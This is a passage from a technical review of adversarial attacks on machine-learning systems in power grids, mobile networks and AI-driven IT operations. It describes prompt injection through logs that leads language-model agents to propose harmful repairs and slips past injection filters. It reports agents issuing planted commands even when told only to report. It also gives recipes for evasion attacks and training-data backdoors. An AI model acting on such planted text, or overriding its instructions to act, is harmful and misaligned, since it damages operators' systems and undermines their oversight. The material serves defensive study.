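To send a repair crew to a chosen wrong place, an attacker must make the model output the label for that zone. When Ardito and colleagues tested attacks aimed at a chosen zone, the zone model's accuracy fell less, to 26.5% under BIM and 63.1% under Carlini–Wagner. These figures measure how often the model still gave the right zone, not how often it gave the attacker's chosen one.

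### Grid events and timing

Other classifiers identify the cause of a disturbance on the grid. They can use data from phasor measurement units, which take many voltage and current readings a second and time-stamp them by satellite so that operators can compare readings from distant places. Ardito and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a convolutional network that distinguished between switching on a line, switching on a capacitor bank, and a fault. The attackers used FGSM and JSMA to make small changes to the voltage or current data.

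An attacker can also alter such readings with counterfeit satellite signals, without access to the unit or its network. The method is crude because the resulting clock error shifts every angle from that unit by the same amount, whereas FGSM sets the direction of change separately for each value. At 60 Hz, a voltage completes a 360° cycle in 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of 1 microsecond shifts the measured angle by about 0.02°. The stealthy attack on a time server described earlier, which moved the clock by about 1 microsecond an hour, would shift the angle by about half a degree in a day.

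### Power-quality recognition

Power-quality models detect distortions in the supply, such as a brief dip in voltage (a sag), a spike or flicker. The 2018 test with voltage signals attacked a small model of this kind. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 255,000 simulated signals in 17 classes, each signal lasting ten cycles, or 0.2 seconds. The model it attacked classified 98.46% of unaltered test signals correctly.

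They adapted an image attack called DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route to a wrong label. Close to the signal, the attack treats the network as linear. For each wrong class, it calculates how far the signal is from the boundary with that class:

distance = |difference between the two scores| / ‖difference between their gradients‖.

The attack moves the signal straight to the nearest boundary, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. On the transformer alarm from the first section, it would need only one step, which would lower the oil reading by 0.099, raise the outdoor reading by 0.062 and lower the gas reading by 0.086. The size of that change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 0.145, compared with 0.173 for FGSM.

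Tian and colleagues also built a universal perturbation from up to 20,000 training signals, adding a small DeepFool change for each signal the model still classified correctly. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained surrogate models on 5% to 20% of the defender's training data.

| Attack | Average change, as a share of the signal's size | Mislabelled, full knowledge | Mislabelled, using a surrogate | Time per signal |
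|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77% | 88% | Not reported | 0.012 seconds |
| DeepFool, adapted to each signal | 0.5% | 98% | 3.5% to 5.3% | 0.22 seconds |
| Universal perturbation | 2.6% | 74% | 72.6% to 76.1% | 1.6 microseconds, after 30 minutes of preparation |

The signals already contained random noise of about 3.2% of their size. A deliberately chosen change about one-sixth the size of that noise made the model mislabel nearly all of them. An engineer looking at the waveform could not see a change that small. This is strong evidence that an otherwise accurate model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

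However, the change adapted to each signal hardly transfers to other models, probably because it stops just beyond the target model's decision boundary and other models' boundaries are slightly different. It also takes longer to compute than the signal lasts, so the attacker would have to delay the readings. The universal perturbation avoids both problems, and it worked about as well when computed on a surrogate model as with full knowledge of the target. It is the more serious threat in practice if the attacker can obtain thousands of suitable signals. A universal perturbation made from only 5,000 signals misled the model 28% of the time.

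The universal perturbation pushed signals from all 16 other classes towards the same label, "notch", which means a brief, repeated cut in the waveform. This is a weakness of the attack, because an operator whose monitor suddenly showed notches everywhere would have good reason to suspect the monitor.

Results like these may be hard for other researchers to check. In 2024, Sánchez Collado and two colleagues surveyed 34 papers on attacks against machine-learning models in power grids. Only four included the attack code, and the team could fully confirm the claims of just one. Another release was missing a universal perturbation and a results file labelled "SAA". That release was probably from Tian and colleagues, who called their universal attack SAA.

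### What would a wrong diagnosis do?

A wrong fault label could send a repair crew to the wrong place, delay the return of power, or lead to a wrong switching action. Ardito and colleagues drew a crew going to zone 3 when the fault is in zone 2, but they did not simulate any of these consequences. The power-quality tests also measured only whether the label was wrong. Tian and colleagues, and Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, measured false state estimates and missed detections, but did not work out how an operator would have dispatched generators as a result.

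If each visit to a wrong zone wastes an hour and the crew then finds the fault, crews would waste about 29 hours over 100 faults at the zone model's normal accuracy. They would waste 84 under the strongest attack, provided the attacker falsified the readings for every fault. The real increase would probably be smaller because dispatchers also know which breaker opened, which smart meters lost power and where customers are calling from. Operators would already be relying on that evidence, since the model sends crews to the wrong zone about three times in ten even without an attack.

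A wrong switching action could be more dangerous. Some distribution networks have software that isolates the faulty section and reconnects the others within minutes. If it isolates the wrong section, it may reconnect the fault. Protection should then cut the power again, but customers suffer a second outage, equipment takes another surge of current, and a fallen line may briefly be live near people.

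Conventional protection relays limit the damage because they don't use the diagnosis model. A relay reads current and voltage from its own instruments next to the line and trips a breaker according to fixed settings. A false label in the control room doesn't stop it from clearing the fault, so the attack mainly affects what happens afterwards. Relays are less independent in newer substations, where they may receive digitised measurements over a local network. An attacker who can falsify those measurements could mislead both the relay and the diagnosis model without needing an adversarial input.

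## What happens when a mobile network's controllers read altered measurements?

On laboratory networks, altered measurements made a controller miss a jammer, and data speeds fell. In simulations, they also led controllers to switch off busy cells and move phones to a cell that reported falsely high quality. Several of these attacks need a malicious program inside the controller with permission to overwrite shared data, which the operator's admission rules are meant to prevent.

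### The controllers and their shared data

An O-RAN base station has three parts, which may come from different vendors. The radio unit sends and receives the signal, the distributed unit does the fast signal processing, and the central unit manages connections and forwards user traffic. The slower of the two controllers hosts rApps and is part of the operator's management platform, Service Management and Orchestration (SMO). This controller sets policies for the near-real-time controller, which hosts xApps. An example of such a policy is the threshold for moving a phone to another cell.

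The near-real-time controller keeps its measurements in a common database. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain that xApps can read, write and modify this data through an interface called the Shared Data Layer. Some xApps need write access because one may prepare data that another uses.

A malicious xApp with write access can change the stored measurements before the target model reads them, so it does not need to find real packets that would produce the altered values.

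### Admission rules and their gaps

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the architecture, has rules for admitting applications. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules and their gaps.

| Rule | What it should prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The application needs a certificate signed by the operator | An unknown program posing as an approved one | The approved program may itself be malicious |
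| The software package carries a cryptographic signature | Tampering after the supplier has signed the package | An intruder at the supplier may add harmful code before signing |
| Access roles limit what each application can read or change | One application interfering with another's data | The operator may grant write access where read access would do |
| The operator vets the application before admitting it | Software that is visibly harmful | Harmful code may stay dormant until later, and most controllers do not monitor an application's behaviour after admission |

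Similar rules apply to rApps, which the management platform authenticates. Excessive write access matters most for the attacks below. For example, an xApp that detects interference has to read signal measurements but doesn't have to change them. A compromised supplier could also deliver a model with a backdoor.

Gajjar and colleagues compare the risk to that in phone app stores, where malicious apps get through despite vetting. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because an operator can install just a few applications from suppliers it has contracts with. Gajjar and colleagues also mention data breaches at Virgin Media O2, NTT Com and SK Telecom. These breaches show that telecom companies make security mistakes, but not that anyone has got a malicious xApp into a live network.

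Read access alone can help an attacker too. The near-real-time controller can share its analytics with approved outside subscribers. In an experiment that Gajjar and colleagues cite, such a subscriber passed the data to a jammer, which then transmitted only when jamming was useful. It did about as much harm as a jammer that was always on, while using much less energy.

### Hiding a jammer from the controller

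Most tests of altered measurements have targeted an xApp that detects jamming. In an early example, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a malicious xApp rewrote the shared data. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model and a perturbation budget of 0.04, PGD reduced the model's accuracy on synthetic signals to zero. The test used a mobile network simulated in MATLAB.

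Chiejina and colleagues moved the test to real radio signals in a laboratory, with a base station, a phone, a jammer and a controller. They built two versions of the detector. One used a spectrogram, an image of signal strength over time and frequency. The other used four measurements: signal quality, data rate, the share of data blocks received with errors, and the current coding setting, which determines how densely the phone packs data into the signal and how much error protection it adds.

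When the detector reported a jammer, the base station adapted the coding to the poor conditions. Otherwise, it used a fixed, fast setting. The malicious xApp had full knowledge of the model and tried to make a jammed signal look normal with either FGSM or five steps of PGD.

| What the detector read | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with a budget of 0.1 | Time from measurement to instruction |
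|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 98% | 0% | 546 milliseconds |
| Four measurements | 97.9% | 3.7% | 56 milliseconds |

Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so the attacks reversed nearly every decision in the test. Chiejina and colleagues then ran uplink traffic for three minutes and switched on the jammer halfway through. Under attack, throughput fell and the error rate rose. FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD, although it is usually the weaker method. The researchers suggest that FGSM's single step let the attacker alter the newest data sooner.

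The detector probably mattered more on the testbed than it would on a commercial network, where base stations normally adapt their coding continuously without waiting for an xApp to report a jammer. The spectrogram version also needs raw radio samples, which the controller doesn't receive under the O-RAN Alliance's usual division of work between the radio and distributed units. The results for the four measurements are therefore more relevant to operators.

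The attacker also needs a jammer. If there is no interference, a false report that the signal is normal changes nothing.

### An attacker who doesn't know the model

Gajjar and colleagues built a similar testbed but removed the assumption that the attacker knows the detector's parameters. Their malicious xApp worked in four steps:

1. It recorded 3,000 spectrograms and the label that the detector gave each one.
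2. It trained several networks to imitate those labels. One design, DenseNet, agreed with the detector on 99.6% of validation samples. A smaller one, MobileNet, agreed on 82.8%.
3. It used one of these surrogates to compute a universal perturbation.
4. It added that perturbation to each new spectrogram in the database.

The attack built the universal perturbation much as in the power-quality tests, by adding up small changes computed for many recorded inputs, but it used FGSM instead of DeepFool to compute them. It kept the total within the budget ε.

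The table shows the detector's accuracy on recorded spectrograms. "Tailored" means that the attacker used FGSM to compute a separate change for each spectrogram.

| Surrogate and attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, tailored | 91.8% | 87.2% | 66.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| DenseNet, universal | 99.4% | 98.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet, tailored | 96.5% | 89.9% | 63.6% | 48.9% | 38.2% |
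| MobileNet, universal | 99.3% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 59.8% |

The larger budgets allow very large changes. Pixel values probably run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move any pixel by up to half its range. The universal perturbations did not use that full budget, and their average change was about 0.16.

Not knowing the model seems to weaken the attack a lot. The white-box attack by Chiejina and colleagues needed a budget of no more than 0.1 to reduce accuracy to zero. At 0.1, the DenseNet universal perturbation by Gajjar and colleagues left accuracy at 98.8%. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different recordings. Gajjar and colleagues call their attack comparable to a white-box attack, with a difference of only 0.09 in the budget.

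The universal perturbation was faster to use on the live network because it was computed in advance, and adding it to a spectrogram takes almost no time. Computing a tailored change on the attacker's computer took 1.4 seconds with MobileNet as the surrogate and 4 seconds with DenseNet. At those speeds, an attacker would miss 64.5% of the spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet, which implies that a new one arrived about every half second.

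Gajjar and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of attack on a live network, using MobileNet. The universal perturbation had been weaker on recordings, but it did more harm here, clearly lowering throughput and raising the error rate. The tailored attack had an inconsistent effect because the detector often read a spectrogram that the attacker had not yet altered.

The size of that harm is uncertain. Gajjar and colleagues plot throughput and errors but do not state the budget used in the live runs. They also chose MobileNet because DenseNet was too slow, but speed does not matter once a universal perturbation is ready, and the DenseNet version might have done more damage.

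A one-second control loop may not stop tailored attacks. Chiejina and colleagues ran such attacks live with some success, probably because their attacker computed gradients on the detector's own small network of about 164,000 parameters. Faster hardware would also help an attacker. Both teams also tested hardened detectors, but their results for distillation conflicted.

### Switching off busy cells

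An rApp usually has minutes to make a decision, which gives an attacker more time. Gajjar and colleagues attacked an rApp that saves electricity by switching cells off when demand is low. Each sector had one coverage cell, which reaches a wide area, and two capacity cells, which add speed in busy places. The model read how much of its radio capacity each cell was using, then chose one of six actions to switch one or both capacity cells on or off.

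The training and test data came from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes for 40 days. A targeted universal perturbation was designed to make the model choose a particular wrong action. The table gives the results with MobileNet, which was the most effective black-box surrogate at the largest budget.

| Budget | Model chose the attacker's action | Model chose any wrong action |
|---|---|---|
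| 0.1 | 14.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 20.9% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 90.0% |

The effect on customers was measured in an emulator that imitated three coverage cells, six capacity cells and their users. At a busy time, the attack switched off two of the six capacity cells. Their users moved to the coverage cell, which then had to serve everyone, and download throughput dropped suddenly. The paper shows the drop in a graph but gives no percentage.

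Here too, the attack needed a large budget to work reliably. If the model's inputs run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 could make a cell that is 90% full look 40% full, and switching that cell off might then be a sensible response to the false figure. The tests did not include an attacker who simply reports that every cell is quiet, so it is hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed.

Tailored changes are also practical against this rApp. Computing 500 of them with PGD and DenseNet took 29.75 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. If the rApp made one decision every 15 minutes, the attacker could prepare about 250 inputs between decisions. The attacker needs a universal perturbation only to mislead the rApp about a much larger area.

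### A cell that misreports its own data

*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) considers networks in which different operators run different cells. An operator that earns money for each phone it serves has a reason to make its cells look better than they are, and it can do so without installing any software in the controller.

One study connected open-source controller software to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones. The controller ran four applications, called xApps. One stored the reports from cells and phones, and another looked for phones with unusually poor service. For each of those phones, a third xApp forecast the quality that neighbouring cells would provide. The traffic-steering xApp used the forecasts to decide whether to switch the phone to one of those cells.

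The rogue cell trained a surrogate of the forecasting model. It then used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only a model's output labels, to find changes to its own reports that would raise the forecast to a better grade. The attacker had to know the network's steering method but not the model's parameters.

The table gives the average number of phones on three of the cells. Cell 5 was rogue in both scenarios, and cell 1 only in the second.

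| Cell | One rogue cell: honest reports | One rogue cell: under attack | Two rogue cells: honest reports | Two rogue cells: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

Cell 5 ended up with about 2.5 times as many phones in both scenarios. The paper's abstract describes the first result as "248.5% greater", but the increase is 148.5%. Cell 6, which was not one of the attackers, lost about half its phones when two cells attacked.

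This is good evidence that the steering system accepted reports it should have checked. It is weaker evidence of harm to customers, because Aizikovich and colleagues counted phones without measuring the service those phones received. They also do not report how far the false values were from the true ones, or what would have happened if the cell had simply reported excellent values for everything.

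Their defence, a detector called MARRS, learns from unaltered reports. Each cell has an autoencoder that compresses a short series of its measurements, such as throughput, signal strength and the number of phones arriving and leaving. A second autoencoder combines that compressed version with an average from the other cells and tries to rebuild the original measurements. A large error suggests the report does not fit the cell's usual behaviour or the state of the network around it.

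MARRS detected every malicious record in the test. Its accuracy was 99.2%, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 1% of legitimate records, or about 35 false alarms an hour for a cell that reported once a second. Requiring several suspicious records before raising an alarm removed the false alarms in the test but made the detector miss some attacks.

MARRS clearly did better than isolation forest, a standard method of finding outliers, for which only 52.2% of alarms were correct. The comparison with a simpler autoencoder is less reliable because, judging by the published figures, about half of the records in that test were malicious, compared with about 18% in the test of MARRS. More importantly, the rogue cell's attack was not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker could look for false reports that improve the quality forecast while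 keeping the reconstruction error low.

### False movements in the 5G core

An attacker can also affect analytics in the 5G core just by connecting devices to the network. The core's analytics function, the NWDAF, can predict which base station a phone will use next and how long it will stay there, so that the network can have capacity ready. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), written partly by Ericsson researchers, tested whether false movements could disrupt these predictions.

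The attacker places two devices with the same cloned subscriber identity near different base stations. The devices take turns connecting, so the network records a single phone moving back and forth, sometimes faster than anyone could travel, without anyone having to carry the devices around. Cloning the identity is the hard part, though earlier researchers had extracted the necessary secret keys from some 3G and 4G SIM cards.

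Al Atiiq and colleagues used the layout of a real Indian network to simulate 10,000 subscribers commuting between home and work. The model trained on four days of data and predicted the fifth. A prediction counted as correct only if both the base station and the length of stay were right. With 100 attacking devices, arranged in 50 pairs, accuracy fell from 75% to 40%.

The average accuracy fell from 75% to 40% because it included predictions of the attackers' unpredictable movements. Accuracy for ordinary customers did not noticeably change, because the model used only each subscriber's own history. For the average to fall that far, the attacking devices must have generated almost half of all the events counted, although they made up only about 1% of the devices.

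Groups of five or ten devices sharing an identity did less damage than pairs, because more of the devices were silent at any time. Carrying a set of devices along a route had little effect. It slightly improved the average for a simulated group that moved at random like taxis, because the attacking devices were easier to predict than the taxis.

The attack could still cause trouble if the operator saw the lower average, assumed its customers had changed their habits, and retrained the model on the false data. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn about this but did not test it. They also found that k-means, a simple method of grouping similar records, could separate the attackers from ordinary users. In their example, the attacking device stayed connected for the same length of time at every stop. An attacker who varied those times would be harder to find, but would probably generate fewer false movements.

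### Parts of O-RAN with little testing

These experiments cover only a few components and applications. In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) compared the threats listed in O-RAN specifications with a collection of studies that had demonstrated an attack or defence. They found little or no such research on the distributed unit, the SMO platform or O-Cloud (the computing infrastructure that runs the controllers and other network software), although the specifications list dozens of threats to these parts. They looked at security in general, and a study outside their collection could fill some of the gaps.

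The lack of testing on these parts matters because they handle the learned models' data or run the models' software. An intruder in the distributed unit could falsify measurements before they reached the shared database, and access roles for xApps would not prevent this. Someone who controlled O-Cloud might be able to change the controller's decisions directly, without misleading a model.

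## Can false telemetry mislead systems that diagnose network faults?

In tests on cloud applications, false text in error logs led language-model agents to propose a harmful repair in about 90% of runs. The attacker only had to send requests that failed, whereas the malicious xApps that altered radio measurements needed write access to a database. The tests show a weakness in this kind of software, but they did not use a telecom operator's network and so do not measure the risk to phone service.

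### From anomaly scores to agents

AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) is software that helps detect faults, find their causes and fix them. It reads metrics (regular measurements such as processor load), logs (records of events) and traces (records of a request's path through the services that handle it).

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed the use of language models in AIOps and describe how older systems analysed logs. Software first split each message into a fixed template and its variable parts. In "User ana not found", the variable part is "ana". A model then learned which sequences of templates were normal and flagged unusual ones. Such models handled one task at a time, and even a minor change to the system could make them much less accurate. Automated repair was mostly limited to sending the incident to the right team or recommending a solution.

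A language model learns from large amounts of text and can read raw log messages. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to fetch logs or run commands. When an alarm goes off, the agent chooses what to look at, reads the results, decides what to check next, and then names a cause and a repair. It may recommend the repair to an engineer or carry it out itself.

Using a language model to diagnose faults gives outsiders a new way to influence the diagnosis, because the model reads text they can write into the logs, such as usernames. A detector that reads only log templates would treat "User ana not found" the same way even if the username were three sentences long.

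### How an outsider's text gets into a log

Software usually records details of failed requests so that engineers can find the cause. A web server may log the address of a missing page, the name of the visitor's browser and the page the visitor came from, and the visitor can choose all three. A failed login may also leave the attempted username in a log. Outsiders can therefore add text to telemetry without being able to edit it, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls telemetry a channel that an adversary can write to.

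Prompt injection is the use of text to divert a language model from what its user wants. Prompt injection through logs is a form of evasion, but the attacker needs no gradient. The attacker also avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem, because the target's own software writes the log entries in response to real requests.

### The attack on cloud agents

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, automated an attack of this kind. It has four steps:

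1. The attacker scans the application's public pages and forms, and identifies some of the software behind them.
2. They write a short text that gives a plausible but false cause for some errors, and a repair to match. The repair would weaken the system's security.
3. A program sends many faulty requests with this text in every field it can safely change. Some of the resulting errors put the text in the telemetry.
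4. The errors set off an alarm, which starts the agent. While looking for the cause, the agent finds the planted explanation.

The explanation seems to fit because the errors are real. The text gives the agent an easy way to finish its task, rather than an instruction to abandon it. The attacker had no inside knowledge of the application, the agent or its language model, and did not know whether an engineer would review the repair.

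The researchers attacked a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service running in a test environment. They used two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and learns from past failures. Each ran on GPT-4o, from 2024, or GPT-4.1, from 2025. The alarm went off after more than 100 web errors in a minute. The three services, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs made 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times.

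| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Language model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable software version 93%, add a malicious software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted, even if no one carried it out. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of the 180 runs by hand and found no mistakes in its judgements.

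The hotel service was the hardest target because an outsider's text reached its telemetry only as part of a web address. Web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, which garbled the explanation. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 for this service, which would make the success rate 78% instead of 82%. On the shop, 100 requests produced only five or six contaminated entries on average. The attack still usually worked, probably because the agent had to read only one of them.

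The attack also worked when the agent inspected the system without an alarm. In a further test using Flash with GPT-4.1, it succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73%), compared with 82% for the same combination when an alarm started the agent.

Agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker's text had not mentioned, and included it in its explanation. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct. Pasquini and colleagues designed the repairs to look reasonable to a person but did not test whether engineers would approve them.

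### Why general filters missed the attack

Ordinary prompt injection failed in the same setting. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten well-known kinds, most of which openly tell the model to ignore its instructions or play a role, against a ReAct agent using GPT-4o on the social network. This combination should have been easy to attack, but the agent never proposed the attacker's repair, and in just over half of the runs it recognised the text as malicious.

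The researchers then tested their attack against three prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel, a research system, detected 15%. None of the filters flagged harmless lines.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found much the same with 32 malicious texts in cloud logs and similar records. Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's none. An open-source filter also detected one, but raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Once Shah removed the surrounding log format, every filter that could examine the texts detected them. A filter trained to spot obvious commands to a model may therefore let through a planted repair that looks like an ordinary maintenance note. Suppliers can update their filters, so these detection rates may already be out of date.

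### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which hides every field identified as one that outsiders can write to. It therefore doesn't have to classify text as malicious or harmless.

Before the agent goes into service, the operator runs the attack program on its own application with a harmless marker in place of the attacker's text. Any telemetry entry that contains the marker has a field open to outsiders. A language model then writes a pattern that recognises that type of entry and locates the field. The researchers recommend that a person check these patterns. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

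Before the agent reads a log entry, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of each open field (one that outsiders can fill) with a label such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original log. In effect, the defence brings back the older separation between templates and variable parts, but only for open fields.

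When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also tested normal diagnosis by running the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 tasks. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

AIOpsShield's result against the attacks is strong because it blocks the channel they use instead of looking for suspicious words. However, the tests didn't include adaptive attackers, who would look for a field that the operator's scan had missed or an entry too irregular for any pattern to match. The operator has an advantage in this search because it can read its own source code. AIOpsShield also can't stop an attacker who has compromised one of the agent's tools or other information sources. It doesn't hide the errors themselves, so an outsider can still send the agent looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

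The evidence that the defence doesn't harm normal diagnosis is weaker. The 12 tasks covered different stages of handling only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port, and neither depends on text from a customer. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those tasks could not reveal any harm. A fault triggered by one unusual username might be harder to diagnose if the agent saw only a label in place of the name.

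### Agents that advise and agents that act

Shah's main experiment compared agents that could make repairs with agents told only to report. It tested each of eight language models on 32 malicious texts, with five attempts per text. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran on a real system.

| Language model | Issued the planted command when allowed to make repairs | Issued it when told only to report |
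|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, but it still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attacks, compared with none on harmless records. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of harmless records, so letting it make repairs would be risky even without an attack. These tests date from April 2026 and do not cover models released since then.

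The agents in the last column still had the tools to make changes. The only safeguard was an instruction not to use them, and Llama often used them anyway. If an operator withholds those tools, the agent can't carry out a planted command.

An agent without such tools can still give bad advice. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acting as an assistant to security analysts. They added four kinds of misleading text to synthetic records of attacks. The table shows the success rate of the most effective kind for each task. As a defence, they told the model that log fields were untrusted data and limited it to a few fixed answers.

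| Task | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Label the event as malicious or benign | 68% | 33% |
| Summarise the event | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 20% |

Most successful attacks on summaries made the model omit or play down the intrusion without calling it benign. An analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to look further. Adding defences did not always help. When the model had only a warning about untrusted data, false claims of authority led it to label 15% of malicious events benign. That share rose to 33% when the model also had to choose from a fixed set of answers.

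Limiting an agent to giving advice prevents planted commands from causing direct damage, but a false diagnosis can still waste time or lead an engineer to make a harmful change. How much human review helps depends on whether the engineer checks the original evidence or only the agent's account of it.

### How much is known about telecom networks?

There is very little direct evidence. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents in network and IT operations published up to 28 August 2026. Of the 185 sources they analysed, 28 directly evaluated language models on these operations, and only one of those was mainly about security. They cite the attack by Pasquini and colleagues as a direct test of telemetry manipulation, and say much of the other security evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

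Thirteen of the 28 sources tested a working system. The table groups these 13 by what each agent was allowed to do. The last column lists plausible effects of a false log entry, not measured ones.

| What the agent may do | Systems | Possible effect of a false log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Find and summarise evidence | 1 | An engineer overlooks the real fault |
| Choose its own queries and name a cause | 7 | An engineer works on the wrong fault |
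| Propose changes or make limited ones | 5 | A harmful change reaches an approver, or the network itself |
| Change the network continuously on its own | 0 | Harmful changes take effect before anyone reviews them |

A few of the systems in the review do work on networks. One, an early prototype, monitored the network of an optical communications conference. Another, Confucius, links several agents to existing network-management tools and checks critical operations before they go ahead. These projects show that operators and researchers are trying such agents, but not how the agents would respond to false telemetry.

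Telecom networks have fields that outsiders can fill. For example, a phone can send the name of the data network it wants to join, and the core may log that name if it refuses the request. Such fields are often short and allow few characters, so a persuasive explanation might not fit. The lower success rate on the hotel service suggests this would make an attack harder, though probably not impossible. AIOpsShield would also need a new way to find open fields, because its scanner explores web pages, not phone signalling.

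For agents that can change a configuration, Bilal and colleagues recommend independent checks that the agent can't bypass. Network engineers already have software that checks whether a proposed configuration would cut off a site or open a forbidden route. It could stop some changes prompted by a false log entry, but only those that break a rule it has been set up to check. Returning a server to a vulnerable software version, the most successful of the harmful repairs above, might leave every route intact, so the operator would also need a rule about approved versions. None of the 13 systems was tested on the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and reversing it if it went wrong.

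## What can an attacker do through training data or a supplied model?

An attacker who has access to a model's training data, or who supplies the finished model, can plant a backdoor, an error that stays hidden until they trigger it. In simulations of local power networks, one backdoor raised operating costs from 1.3% to 18.5% above the lowest possible, while the model's ordinary forecasts stayed close to those of a clean model. However, the attacker normally also has to alter the model's live inputs to trigger the backdoor.

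### Three aims

| Aim | Example | What an ordinary accuracy test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model worse everywhere | Random noise in a load forecaster's past data | A general fall in accuracy |
| Shift one class of decisions | An electricity thief's readings enter the training data labelled "honest", so a theft detector learns to accept them | Little, unless the operator checks that class separately |
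| Plant a backdoor | A model forecasts too much solar power, but only after a chosen pattern in recent readings | Almost nothing, because the test data do not contain the trigger |

A model that gets worse everywhere is the easiest to deal with, because the operator can see accuracy fall and keep the old model. A shift in one class of decisions is harder to notice. Sánchez Collado's poisoned detector missed more than twice as many attacks but stayed near 99% accurate overall.

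Training a backdoored model combines two goals. Write t for the trigger and y* for the output that the attacker wants. The model learns to

minimise [average L(f(x), y) on clean records] + [average L(f(x + t), y*) on poisoned records].

A large model can do well on both, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger.

### Why retraining gives an attacker more chances

Operators have good reason to retrain their models on recent field data, since demand, equipment and traffic change. But each retraining gives an attacker another chance to add false records, and the attacker may be able to tell from the operator's behaviour whether an attempt worked.

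Attackers can also change the training data slowly. Suppose an operator retrains an anomaly detector every month and rejects the new data if the average reading has changed by more than 5% since the month before. An attacker who raises the average by 2% a month passes every check, and after a year the detector accepts readings 27% higher than it used to. New heat pumps or electric cars could cause a similar trend, and the operator retrains the detector to keep up with such changes, so it can't simply reject data that drift.

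A comparison with data from a year earlier would show the full 27%, but not its cause. An independent measurement would help more. If customers' meters report a steady rise that the substation's meter does not, the likely cause is false data or faulty meters.

The forecasting attacks below do not settle how well slow poisoning works, because each planted its backdoor in a single training process.

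### A backdoor aimed at the operator's decision

Distribution networks carry electricity from substations to customers, and many now take in power from solar panels and small wind farms. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated four standard networks of this kind, with 13 to 123 connection points. Its attack, GridTroj, targets a model that reads one, three or seven days of past data and forecasts the next day in 15-minute steps.

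The attacker prepares the backdoor in five steps:

1. They raise or lower each part of the next day's forecast by up to 30% and find the part where this harms the operator's decisions most.
2. They search past data for a real stretch of generation that would cause great harm if the operator wrongly expected it, then adjust it slightly within physical limits. The model will learn to forecast this curve.
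3. They choose which inputs will carry the trigger. Three of the seven available inputs worked best.
4. They find which parts of the past data most influence the chosen part of the forecast, and place the trigger there. With three days of past data, three separate pieces worked best.
5. They train the forecaster and a small trigger generator in turn. The generator computes the trigger from recent readings and learns to keep it small, smooth and physically possible.

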